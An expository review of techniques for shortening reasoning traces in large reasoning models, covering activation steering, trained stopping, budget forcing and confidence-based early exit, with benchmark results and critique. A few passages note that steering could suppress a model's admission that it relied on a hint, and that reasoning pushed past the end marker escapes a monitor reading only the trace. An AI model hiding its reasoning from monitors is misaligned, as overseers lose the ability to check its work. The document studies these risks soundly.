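Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* that the benefit of steering more strongly soon levels off and then reverses. They attribute this to noise in the steering vector. Because the vector is averaged over a limited number of traces, it picks up chance differences in thousands of dimensions, while overthinking seems to involve only a few. Manifold Steering finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most and keeps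 only the part of the vector along them. If the states in the two-number example varied only along the line through (−1, 1), the method would replace (−3, 4) with (−3.5, 3.5) and discard the remaining (0.5, 0.5). On models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it cut tokens by up to 71% without loss of accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks. *CATS* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) instead uses a separately weighted vector for each of six kinds of redundancy, and shortened traces by 25% on average.

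A steering vector moves every state by the same amount, even if the vector has no noise. Suppose states are one-dimensional, with verbose states at 0 and 10 and concise states at 7 and 9. The averages are 5 and 8, so the steering vector is +3, which moves the verbose states to 3 and 13. Their average now matches the concise average, but the state that began at 10, close to the concise state at 9, has moved away from it.

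*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to compute a different shift for each state. It uses flow matching, a technique from image generation. Training pairs a verbose state x₀ with a concise state x₁ and picks a point between them, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The network learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, from xₜ and t. In the one-dimensional example, it could learn to move the state at 0 by +7 and the state at 10 by −1. Steering starts from the model's current state and follows the network's predictions in small steps. By the team's measures, the resulting states were on average 5.4 times closer to the concise ones than those produced by SEAL, which adds a fixed vector to discourage reflection.

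This steering method, FlowSteer, raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy over five benchmarks from 68.5% to 74.5% and cut its tokens by 22%. The team stopped every run at 10,000 tokens, or 15,000 on AIME 2024, and always took the most probable next token. These settings seem to have lowered the unsteered models' scores. The 1.5B version scored 66.6% on MATH500 without steering and 79.6% with it, but *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026) reports 82.1% for the same model without steering. Much of FlowSteer's gain on that model may therefore come from runs that finished with steering but would otherwise have reached the token limit.

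Hou and colleagues correct only the states that stray. They gave a model 300 training questions together with the answers, asked for short solutions, and recorded the activations at paragraph breaks. These formed a compact region, with the activations from ordinary traces scattered around it. The team enclosed the region with eight flat boundaries, each of the form w·u + b ≤ 0. At every paragraph break in a new trace, the software checks whether the state z lies inside. If not, it moves z to the nearest point u that does:

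minimise ½‖z − u‖² subject to wₘ·u + bₘ ≤ 0 for every boundary m.

If the region contained every point whose first number is at most 2, a state of (3, 2) would move to (2, 2), and a state of (1, 5) would not move. The software makes this correction in 10 to 16 dimensions and leaves the rest of the state unchanged to avoid disturbing the content of the problem.

Across four models and six benchmarks, including programming and science questions, this method cut tokens by 12% to 53% and raised accuracy in all 24 model-benchmark pairs. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 26.9% to 39.0%. However, a prompt asking for concise reasoning raised that score to 33.8%, and on each of the four models the prompt alone achieved more than half of the AIME 2025 gain, though it saved fewer tokens. Any pressure towards brevity may therefore produce part of the improvement. Oddly,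 the region comes from text in which a model explains an answer it already has.

### Steered traces as training data

Steering requires access to the activations every time the model runs. *S3-CoT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses steering only to produce training data. To find a direction for reasoning length, it adds a request for long or short reasoning to the same question and compares the residual stream at the end of the prompt. This avoids differences in authorship and difficulty, but the direction may partly represent the request itself.

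The team then steered each model at several strengths on GSM8K questions to produce shorter versions of its own traces. Steering too hard, or at too many layers, made the models repeat themselves, and no single setting worked for every model. The team kept the traces with correct answers. In a variant that needs no answer key, it kept only questions for which traces of different lengths gave the same answer. For a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model, this filter left 5,655 of 6,838 samples, 99.9% of them correct. Fine-tuning started with traces at 90% to 100% of their original length and gradually added shorter ones, because training on the shortest versions had reduced accuracy.

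The fine-tuned 7B model wrote 31% less on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.2%. On AIME 2024 it wrote 13% less, and its accuracy stayed at 51.1%. Training that rewards brevity directly can shorten output much more. In the same comparison, one model trained this way averaged 2,880 tokens over four benchmarks, compared with 5,487 for S3-CoT, with almost the same average accuracy.

Other results suggest that such data is useful because of the steering. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the shortest correct traces it wrote without steering, which saved 0.2% of tokens on 1,000 mathematics questions. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct steered traces saved 33.2%, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

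### Editing a description of the activation

Vitenko derives the steering vector from edited text instead of a collection of long and short traces. The method uses a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of models. One model describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation.

Vitenko took a single trace, in which the small model Qwen3-1.7B solves a competition problem, and found 35 paragraph breaks just before the model expresses doubt. At each break, the description of the activation ends with a prediction of the coming text, for example "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?" Vitenko replaced this ending with a prediction that the solution simply continues, turned both versions into activations, and subtracted. The average of the 35 differences, scaled to length 1, is the steering direction N. The software adds it at every paragraph break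 after the first 256 tokens:

h ← h + α‖h‖N.

At the main setting for this model, α = 1, the added vector is as long as the state itself.

On the full GSM8K test, VERS saved 45.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Random vectors of the same size, a control that the 2025 tests of ASC lacked, didn't shorten the text. Vitenko also checked whether edits left in the KV cache disturb later tokens, an effect that ASC's bound ignores. The edits changed 99.1% of later token probabilities by less than 20%, though this may not hold for a method that steers at every token. As with ASC, prompting was competitive on easy questions. Asking for concision saved 34.9% of tokens on GSM8K with almost no change in accuracy.

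On MATH-500, VERS saved 31.3% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Nearly all of the loss was on harder problems. Accuracy fell by 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and 8.2 points on the five difficulty levels, from easiest to hardest.

### Accuracy on hard problems

The studies that used competition problems disagree about whether steering helps or hurts.

| Study | Model | Problems | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
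|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% → 53.3% | 15% |
| Li and colleagues | QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 63.3% → 76.7% | 9% |
| Hou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 26.9% → 39.0% | 19% |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 67.1% → 70.4% | 18% |
| Du and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B | AIME 2024 | 51.1% → 51.1% | 13% |
| Vitenko | Qwen3-1.7B | 128 from four competitions | 50.0% → 43.0% | 14% |
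| Vitenko | Qwen3-235B | 128 from four competitions | 83.4% → 77.8% | 23% |

Some of this is chance. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and Li and colleagues ran each once, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. Their gain on the 7B model was one problem. Hou and colleagues ran each AIME problem 16 times, and Vitenko ran each of the 128 problems eight times, so their results deserve more weight.

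The effect also seems to depend on the model. In Hou and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, SEAL raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 4.2 points and lowered Qwen3-14B's by 5.4 points. Vitenko measured lower accuracy with SEAL on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, though the drop on the 8B model could be due to chance. Steering may help a model that tends to repeat its reasoning until it runs out of tokens, and harm one whose checks find real mistakes.

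Vitenko tried to suppress the unneeded checks while sparing the useful ones, which proved difficult. Of the passages of doubt in 1,000 ordinary traces, 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 41% left a right answer unchanged. In most of the others, the answer was wrong both before and after. A direction built only from the unneeded checks was almost identical to one built from the useful ones, so adding it suppressed both. A simple classifier could still predict useful checks from the activations with an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But skipping steering wherever the classifier predicted a useful check gave no better accuracy than skipping the same share of places at random, and it saved fewer tokens.

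Neither version of the ASC paper reports results on competition sets such as AIME. The MATH500 averages can't substitute for them, because the hardest level makes up only about a quarter of that benchmark. A loss of 8 points on that level would lower the average by about 2 points, not much more than its sampling error.

### What steered traces reveal

These experiments measure accuracy, length and speed, and give little evidence about whether a steered trace still shows how the model reached its answer. Vitenko asked a language model to judge 200 pairs of correct traces, and it accepted 85.0% of the ordinary ones and 83.5% of the steered ones as worked examples for a student. This tests how well the solutions read, not whether they are faithful. Steering can also hurt readability. On the competition problems, full-strength steering made Qwen3-1.7B switch into Chinese in 37% of rollouts.

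Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't teach a model to do more in each forward pass, as training might. It could still lead a model to skip writing a step that it can already do internally, and accuracy and token counts wouldn't reveal this.

ASC might also remove text that matters to a monitor but not to the answer, because its vector points away from English prose and towards equations. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the model admits in English prose that it used a colleague's answer. Steering would probably make that admission less likely but leave the multiplication, which isn't prose, in place. A hint test could check this easily, because the researcher can run the same model on the same questions and change only γ.

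## Steering activations to curb reflection and trigger stopping

A steering vector built from long and short traces steers the model away from everything that makes a trace long, which may include steps it needs. Some methods target only reflection, the text in which a model checks or doubts what it has already written. Another method trains the model to stop once it has an answer. Whether either approach is safe depends on how often the text it cuts would have corrected a mistake.

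### Sorting steps into types

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning trace into execution steps, which carry the solution forward; reflection steps, which check earlier work; and transition steps, which switch to another approach. The method reduces reflection and transition.

1. The model solves 1,000 training problems, and software splits each trace at its blank lines.
2. A keyword list sorts the steps. A step that begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check" counts as reflection. One that begins with "Alternatively" or mentions "another approach" counts as transition. Everything else counts as execution.
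3. The team records the activations of one layer at the blank line of each step. The steering vector is the average for execution minus the average for reflection and transition together.
4. On a new problem, the software adds the vector at the end of every step, which makes the model more likely to carry on with the solution.

Sorting by keyword is crude. A model that writes "408 ÷ 24 = 17" after multiplying 17 by 24 is checking its work, but the sorting treats the line as execution because it contains no keyword.

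The team first tested SEAL with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and then with sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Model | Benchmark | Tokens, greedy | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH500 | 4,526 → 3,154 | 67.0% → 78.0% | 79.9% → 81.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 3,389 → 2,661 | 85.8% → 89.4% | 89.7% → 91.3% |
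| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 8,205 → 6,923 | 18.5% → 28.5% | 29.6% → 32.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 6,856 → 5,974 | 44.5% → 51.7% | 49.7% → 56.3% |

The 11-point gain in the first row is the paper's headline result, but sampling without SEAL helped that model even more. Greedy decoding tends to trap small models in loops, and much of SEAL's gain for this model probably comes from breaking them. SEAL still improved the 7B model's programming results with sampling, so breaking loops doesn't explain all of its benefit. On the stronger QwQ-32B-Preview, SEAL cut token use on MATH500 by 19% and raised overall accuracy by 0.6 points, but accuracy on the two hardest levels fell by 1.1 points.

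When the team reversed the target and weakened execution, the 7B model's score on MATH500 dropped to 65.0%. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. On one MATH500 problem, suppressing experts associated with execution left the model repeating a meaningless multiplication until it ran out of tokens. With experts associated with reflection suppressed instead, the model still solved the problem and still checked its answer four times. This is a single sample, but it suggests that suppressing experts associated with a behaviour doesn't always remove that behaviour.

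Like ASC, SEAL might also make a model less likely to admit that it relied on a hint, because the keyword list would label a sentence like "Wait, my colleague's note gives 408" as reflection.

### Reflection and difficulty

Part of the case for SEAL is that wrong answers contain more reflection and transition than right ones, but hard problems could cause both the errors and the reflection. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that their 1.5B model was right in 14% of mathematics traces that changed strategy midway and in 33% of those that didn't. The gap shrank to 8 points when they compared traces for the same problem, which suggests that differences between problems explained much of it. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, since a model may change strategy because its first attempt is already failing.

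*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test by varying the amount of reflection on the same questions. It uses a vector much like SEAL's and averages results over ten runs. The table shows the effect of its strongest suppression of reflection.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens saved | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.1% → 88.3% | 49% | 86.0% → 82.1% | 32% |
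| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.2% → 95.1% | 43% | 91.4% → 89.2% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.5% → 96.4% | 32% | 93.1% → 92.7% | 21% |

Reflection was close to useless on easy problems for the two larger models, but the 8B model needed some, especially on MATH-500. Encouraging more reflection helped very little. It raised the 8B model's MATH-500 score by 0.9 points and its token use by 50%.

The models also seem to reflect in response to uncertainty. Yan and colleagues found that the 8B model was, on average, less certain of its next token in steps just before a reflection than in other steps.

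### Separating reflection from general reasoning

Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection Steering* that the difference between average activations on reflective passages and on other passages captures more than reflection. The model is reasoning in both, so the subtraction would cancel general reasoning activity if it were equally strong in each. But reflective passages also differ from other passages in content, position and length, so some of that activity remains in the vector, and steering against the vector weakens useful reasoning too.

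To estimate the shared activity, the team averages all the activations, reflective or not, and scales the result to length 1. Call this direction μ and the raw difference r. The method removes the part of r that lies along μ:

d = r − (μ·r)μ.

Suppose the first number in a state measures general reasoning and the second measures reflection. Reflective states average (5, 2) and the others average (3, −2), so the difference is r = (2, 4). With equally many of each, the overall average is (4, 0), which scales to μ = (1, 0), so μ·r = 2. Subtracting the general reasoning component from r leaves d = (2, 4) − 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 4), or (0, 1) when scaled to length 1.

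The method then takes away a share of whatever a state has along d, instead of adding the same shift everywhere:

h ← h − (1 − α)(d·h)d.

At the main setting, α = 0.7, steering removes 30% of the reflection component. It changes a state of (6, 3) to (6, 2.1) and leaves (6, 0), which has no reflection, unchanged. The raw vector, scaled to (0.45, 0.89), would change (6, 0) to (5.64, −0.72), weakening the reasoning even though there was no reflection to remove.

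The full method also filters noise out of r, much as Manifold Steering does, and steers only the layers that responded steadily in a small trial. It reduced token use by an average of 16.9% across six combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MATH-500 | 95.1% → 94.9% | 4,679 → 3,657 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPQA-Diamond | 71.9% → 70.4% | 7,091 → 5,605 | 21.0% |
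| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 93.6% → 93.2% | 4,345 → 4,060 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 57.6% → 56.1% | 8,485 → 7,670 | 9.6% |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 75.6% → 74.8% | 3,617 → 2,662 | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 65.2% → 63.1% | 7,599 → 6,401 | 15.8% |

Accuracy fell in all six tests, by about 1 point on average. Any one loss could be chance, but if steering had no effect, accuracy would fall in all six only once in 64 tries, assuming the tests are independent. QwQ-32B's unsteered score of 75.6% on MATH-500 is also odd, because Azizi's and Yan's teams both measured about 93%. Perhaps the grading rejected many correct answers because of their format.

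The team also ran a stricter test of the 30B model on 500 fresh mathematics problems, with criteria fixed in advance. The method cut token use by 21.0%, well above the 10% target. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but given the uncertainty, the loss could have been as large as 1.7 points, so the method did not meet the criterion of ruling out a loss of more than 1 point.

The evidence that the projection protects reasoning is weak. Without the projection, the 30B model used 43% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond instead of 21% fewer, and its accuracy was 67.2% instead of 70.7%, a difference of seven questions out of 198. The unprojected vector also removed twice as much text, which might have lowered accuracy in any case. A fairer comparison would weaken the unprojected vector until both versions saved the same number of tokens.

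### Training a model to stop

In *The Halt Vector* (2026), Jayabahu and Adeleke train the effect of steering into the model itself, in this case R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

They built their vector from rollouts with correct answers. In each rollout, they found the point after which the model always gave the first token of the right answer a probability of at least 90%, then subtracted the average state before that point from the average state after it. Adding a small multiple of this vector at layer 18 shortened traces by 31%. In a test at layer 6, a control vector of the same size did not change trace length, so the shortening comes from the vector's direction rather than from disturbing the model's activations. But accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%, because constant steering stops the model whether or not it has found the answer.

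The training therefore has to supply the timing. The researchers cut each training trace at successive points, added a short text that made the model answer immediately, and noted the earliest cut that gave a correct answer. From this "forced-answer point" on, the model should behave as if someone were steering it. The target for its state at token t is

h*(t) = h₀(t) + s(t) · c · û,

where h₀ is the original model's state, û is the halt vector scaled to length 1, c is a quarter of the length of a typical state, and s(t) rises to 1 at the forced-answer point and stays there. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in layers 0 to 18 of the network's 28. The training penalises the squared distance between the adapted state and the target, along with the usual errors in predicting text. The later layers stay fixed, so they should respond to the new state as they would to real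 steering.

Matching the whole state proved essential. Suppose h₀ is (3, 2), û is (0, 1) and c is 1, so the target is (3, 3). The state (9, 3) would also satisfy an objective that only requires a large enough second number, but the later layers might not produce sensible output from it. When the researchers tried such an objective, the most strongly trained version's traces became 43% longer and its accuracy fell to 57%.

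With the full target, thinking tokens on the 24 training problems fell from 6,516 to 4,911, and accuracy fell from 0.812 to 0.792. The researchers sampled four answers per problem, so the drop in accuracy is two fewer correct answers out of 96.

The researchers chose these 24 problems because the model could already answer them correctly well before the end of its trace, so much of the later text was bound to be removable. Selecting them required an answer key and excluded problems on which the model needs to think until the end, where early stopping would do the most damage. A 25% saving on these problems, after training on them, shows that the method can work but not how much it would save on other problems.

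The other tests are more informative. On problems with no early answer point, the adapter cut tokens by 13%, and accuracy rose from 0.719 to 0.750. On MATH500 and three competition sets, it cut tokens by 20% to 24%, with changes in accuracy between −2.0 and +2.7 points. So the selection doesn't seem to have inflated the reduction by much. But some of the reduction comes from runs that would not otherwise have finished. On AIME 2025, 38% of the original model's runs reached the 16,000-token limit, compared with 9% after training.

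### When short reasoning does harm

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, found that the shortest traces from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were less accurate than average, even though one might expect them to belong to the easiest questions. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the 8B model answered 85.5% of questions correctly overall but only 78.6% in the shortest 5% of its traces.

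The team defined a direction for reasoning length as the difference in average activations between GSM8K traces of more than 1,000 tokens and those of fewer than 100. Steering towards short traces lowered accuracy in all three models tested. Steering towards long traces raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by about 10 points but lowered the 1.5B model's by about as much. It did not reliably help on the hardest MATH problems.

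ASC's vector towards short traces left accuracy almost unchanged, which seems to contradict this result, but the two vectors probably represent different things. GPT-4o's short traces for ASC were complete solutions in compact notation, while the models that wrote the traces of under 100 tokens may have skipped steps.

ThinkEdit weakens a model's tendency to reason briefly by changing its weights. It measures how strongly each attention head's average output points in the short direction, picks the top 2% of heads, and removes the component along that direction from their output weights. Reflection Steering uses the same projection. If the short direction were (0, 1), a head that added (2, 3) to the residual stream before the edit would add (2, 0) after it.

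The edit raised GSM8K accuracy from 82.3% to 89.0% in the 8B model and from 90.8% to 93.5% in the 14B model, while average length grew by less than 4%. On MATH-500 the gains were below 1 point. For the shortest 5% of traces on the hardest MATH level, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, but the shortest traces before and after the edit may come from different questions. The edited model may write more on questions it used to answer briefly, which leaves easier ones among the shortest. Its accuracy on the whole level rose by only 0.4 points.

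A prompt might have the same effect as editing the model. Sun and colleagues deliberately left out the usual instruction to reason step by step. Yan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, included it, and in their tests the unedited 8B and 14B models scored 90.1% and 95.2% on GSM8K, higher than the edited models scored without the instruction.

### When a second check corrects an error

A check can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. If a share p of the answers is right before the check, a wrong answer has a chance c of being corrected, and a right one has a chance b of being spoiled, then accuracy changes by

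(1 − p)c − pb.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro provide figures for all three. They had small models answer mathematics questions, then asked again with an added sentence telling the model to reconsider. Of 320,000 answers, 32.2% were right at first. The second attempt corrected 50,574 and spoiled 23,500, which raised accuracy to 40.6%. Those counts imply that the model corrected 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled 23% of its right ones. It gained only because it had more wrong answers than right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would lose by reconsidering.

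*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found roughly this pattern on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. On medium-difficulty questions, prompting the model to self-reflect helped when most of its candidate answers were wrong and often did harm when half or more were right.

Trained reasoning models check their work much more selectively. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues used a language model to find every candidate answer in the traces of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected it, close to the 1.8% that Vitenko found for passages of doubt. The table shows the accuracy of the first candidate answer and the final one.

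| Model | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% → 52.1% | 59.0% → 64.3% | 85.2% → 90.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% → 82.1% | 72.7% → 80.3% | 92.2% → 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6% → 90.0% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 95.2% → 98.4% |

Reflection is less wasteful than its low rate of correction suggests, because most first answers had no error to correct. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 7.8% of the time and its final answer 2.6% of the time, so the later text removed two thirds of the errors. By the formula above, accuracy can rise from such a high starting point only if a right answer is less than a twelfth as likely to change as a wrong one. But some of these corrections may not be real, because human checkers accepted 94% of the extracted answers, and an intermediate result mistaken for an answer would look like an error that the model then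 fixed.

Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B when a small detector model judged that it had reached its first answer. This saved 30% of tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, although reflection had added only 0.4 points, so part of the loss probably comes from the detector stopping the model in the wrong place.

Jayabahu and Adeleke's *The Halt Vector* reports much worse effects from later reasoning in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than Kang and colleagues do. On its development problems, the later text reversed a correct answer 21.0% of the time and corrected a wrong one 5.1% of the time, whereas Kang and colleagues found that reflection raised the same model's average accuracy from 61.5% to 64.4%. The results differ partly because *The Halt Vector* compares the final answer with the best moment at which the model could have stopped,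 which requires the answer key to identify. If a model wavers between the right answer and a wrong one and ends on the wrong one, this method counts it as having known the answer and lost it. Kang and colleagues start from the first answer the model writes, which is closer to what a real stopping rule could use.

The main results for SEAL, ReflCtrl and Reflection Steering are overall accuracies, which don't show how many corrections are lost to steering. If steering makes a model miss ten corrections but escape ten endless loops, its accuracy stays the same. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) shows how to count the lost corrections directly. It steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 100 GSM8K problems that the model had previously solved by explicitly checking or reconsidering, and the model still solved 97. But that steering was not meant to suppress reflection and barely reduced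 it, and the problems were easy, so the result doesn't show how many corrections SEAL would lose on a competition problem.

Readers also can't always tell from the trace whether the model has corrected a mistake. *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through traces, describes "fake" corrections, in which the model changes its wording but keeps reasoning from the original mistake.

Reflection can also be useful in training even when it does little as the model answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two conventional models on correct traces cut off at either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the longer traces made the models about 4 points more accurate, almost entirely because their first answers were better. Removing reflection from training data may therefore lead a model to make more mistakes on its first try.

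## Token limits, early stopping and banned words

Developers can also shorten a trace without changing the model's activations or weights, by ending the trace early, skipping it, or banning certain words. Most of these controls are easy to apply, but they interrupt a model that was trained to finish its reasoning, which makes their effects on accuracy harder to interpret.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

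A reasoning model ends its trace with a special marker and then writes its answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) controls the length of the trace through this marker, a technique called budget forcing. When the trace reaches a maximum length, the software inserts the marker, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To enforce a minimum, the software blocks the marker and adds "Wait". In the paper's example, a model counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its trace. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question and finds three.

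The team tested budget forcing on s1-32B, a conventional model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces. Forcing it to continue raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often made the model loop.

Asking for a given length worked less well. When the prompt set a token limit, s1-32B kept to it in only two of five test runs, because it can't count tokens reliably. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

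### Skipping the trace

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) test a method called NoThinking. They fill in the trace in advance with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and the end marker, and the model continues from there. The model still writes out a solution before its final answer, so the results don't show what it can do without any written reasoning.

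Limited to 700 tokens, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 51.3% on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition with NoThinking and 28.9% with ordinary reasoning. A compact solution often fits into 700 tokens but an ordinary trace usually doesn't, so this mostly compares finished short solutions with interrupted long ones. At around 3,500 tokens, ordinary reasoning was more accurate. Without a limit, NoThinking used a fifth to a half as many tokens as ordinary reasoning but was less accurate on most benchmarks. The exceptions were two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, where it did equally well.

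Other models lost more accuracy with NoThinking. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested it as a baseline. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 25.3%. QwQ-32B's fell from 73.3% to 46.7%, and the model still wrote 7,980 tokens, so it hadn't really skipped its reasoning. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two forms of this behaviour. Some models resume reasoning and close it with a second end marker, and others resume without writing one.

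### Stopping at a confident answer

A fixed token limit applies regardless of how far the model has got in its reasoning. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead presents DEER, a method that repeatedly tests whether the model is ready to answer.

1. The model reasons as usual until it produces "Wait", which often begins a check or a new approach.
2. The software replaces "Wait" with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
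3. The software takes the probability of the most likely token at each of the n positions in the trial answer and averages them: C = (1/n) Σ max p(aₜ).
4. If C is above a threshold, such as 0.95, the software removes the trial answer and inserts the end marker, and the model writes its final answer.
5. Otherwise, the software removes the trial answer and restores "Wait", and the model carries on to the next "Wait".

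Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 24 wrongly gets 398. At the next "Wait", the probabilities for the three digits of its trial answer are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so C is 0.80 and the model continues. It then corrects the error, and the digits of its new trial answer, 408, have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. C is 0.98, so the trace ends.

The average can stay high even when the model is unsure of one crucial token. If a model writes a 100-token program and is certain of every token except one, to which it gives a probability of 0.5, C is still 0.995. Yang and colleagues suspect that this dilution affects DEER on programming tasks.

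High confidence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. DEER therefore also requires these models to write the end marker themselves after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a version of DEER that relied only on this marker was more accurate than one that relied only on confidence.

On four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, DEER shortened output by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The conference version by Yang and colleagues (2026) covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks, and reports output reductions of 19.1% to 80.1% and accuracy gains of 0.3 to 5.0 points. Some of the accuracy gain may come from breaking loops, as with SEAL. The 2025 tests used greedy decoding, and in one example the uninterrupted model kept checking its work and never answered.

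### Reading correctness from hidden states

A probe can make the same decision without a trial answer. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes the probe as a small network that takes the model's hidden state at some point in the trace and estimates the chance that the model's current answer is correct. The trace ends when the estimate passes a threshold. Training the probe requires examples of right and wrong intermediate answers, but no answer key is needed after that.

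*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes can easily predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is correct, and that models often keep checking answers that are already right. Researchers also use probes to test how early a model commits to an answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

A probe that works well on easy problems can still stop the model at many wrong answers on hard ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of right intermediate answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of intermediate answers are right, 97% of the answers it accepts are right. If only 30% are right, that figure falls to 79%, although the probe's error rates are the same.

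### Easy and hard problems under the same cut

Yang and colleagues took complete traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, kept the first 20% of the reasoning steps in each, and made the model answer. Of the questions it had originally answered correctly, it still got 60.8% right on MATH-500 but only 35.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guessing would get about 25% right on GPQA-Diamond, since each question has four options.

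NoThinking also reduced accuracy more on harder problems. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B lost 38 points on AMC 2023 and 56 points on the harder AIME 2024. *AdaptThink* (2025) similarly found that a long trace helps notably only on challenging problems, and it trains models to decide when to write one.

DEER adjusts to difficulty to some extent. It stopped the 14B model early on 97.4% of MATH-500 problems and 73.2% of GPQA questions.

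### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Inserting the end marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, ran DEER on four models and found that some kept reasoning in the answer and then wrote a second end marker. QwQ-32B did so in 33.9% of runs, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in 16.3%, and the other two in about 2%. None of the four did this when they ended their traces themselves.

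The additional text resembled an ordinary trace. It often contained "Wait", while the text after the second marker rarely did. It also tended to be longer when DEER had removed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67 in the 14B model. The table shows averages over five benchmarks for ordinary runs and runs with DEER.

| Model | Accuracy | Trace tokens | Answer tokens | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
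| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.7% → 42.5% | 5,635 → 4,157 | 769 → 1,059 | 19% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.9% → 73.3% | 4,156 → 3,262 | 547 → 1,252 | 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.5% → 82.9% | 5,510 → 3,743 | 822 → 917 | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.1% → 83.2% | 4,868 → 2,707 | 636 → 2,282 | 9% |

QwQ-32B's trace shrank by 44% but its total output by only 9%, so a study that counts only trace tokens can greatly overstate the savings. People can still read the reasoning that moved into the answer, but a monitor that reads only the trace would miss it. The distilled models also lost accuracy here, whereas Yang and colleagues reported gains for them.

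Koh and colleagues then made the stop more effective by increasing later tokens' attention to the inserted marker. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the 14B model had kept reasoning after the stop, its answers became less than half as long and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. The model had apparently been using these answers to redo some of the reasoning that DEER had cut. On the other 401 problems, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.5%.

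### Banning words

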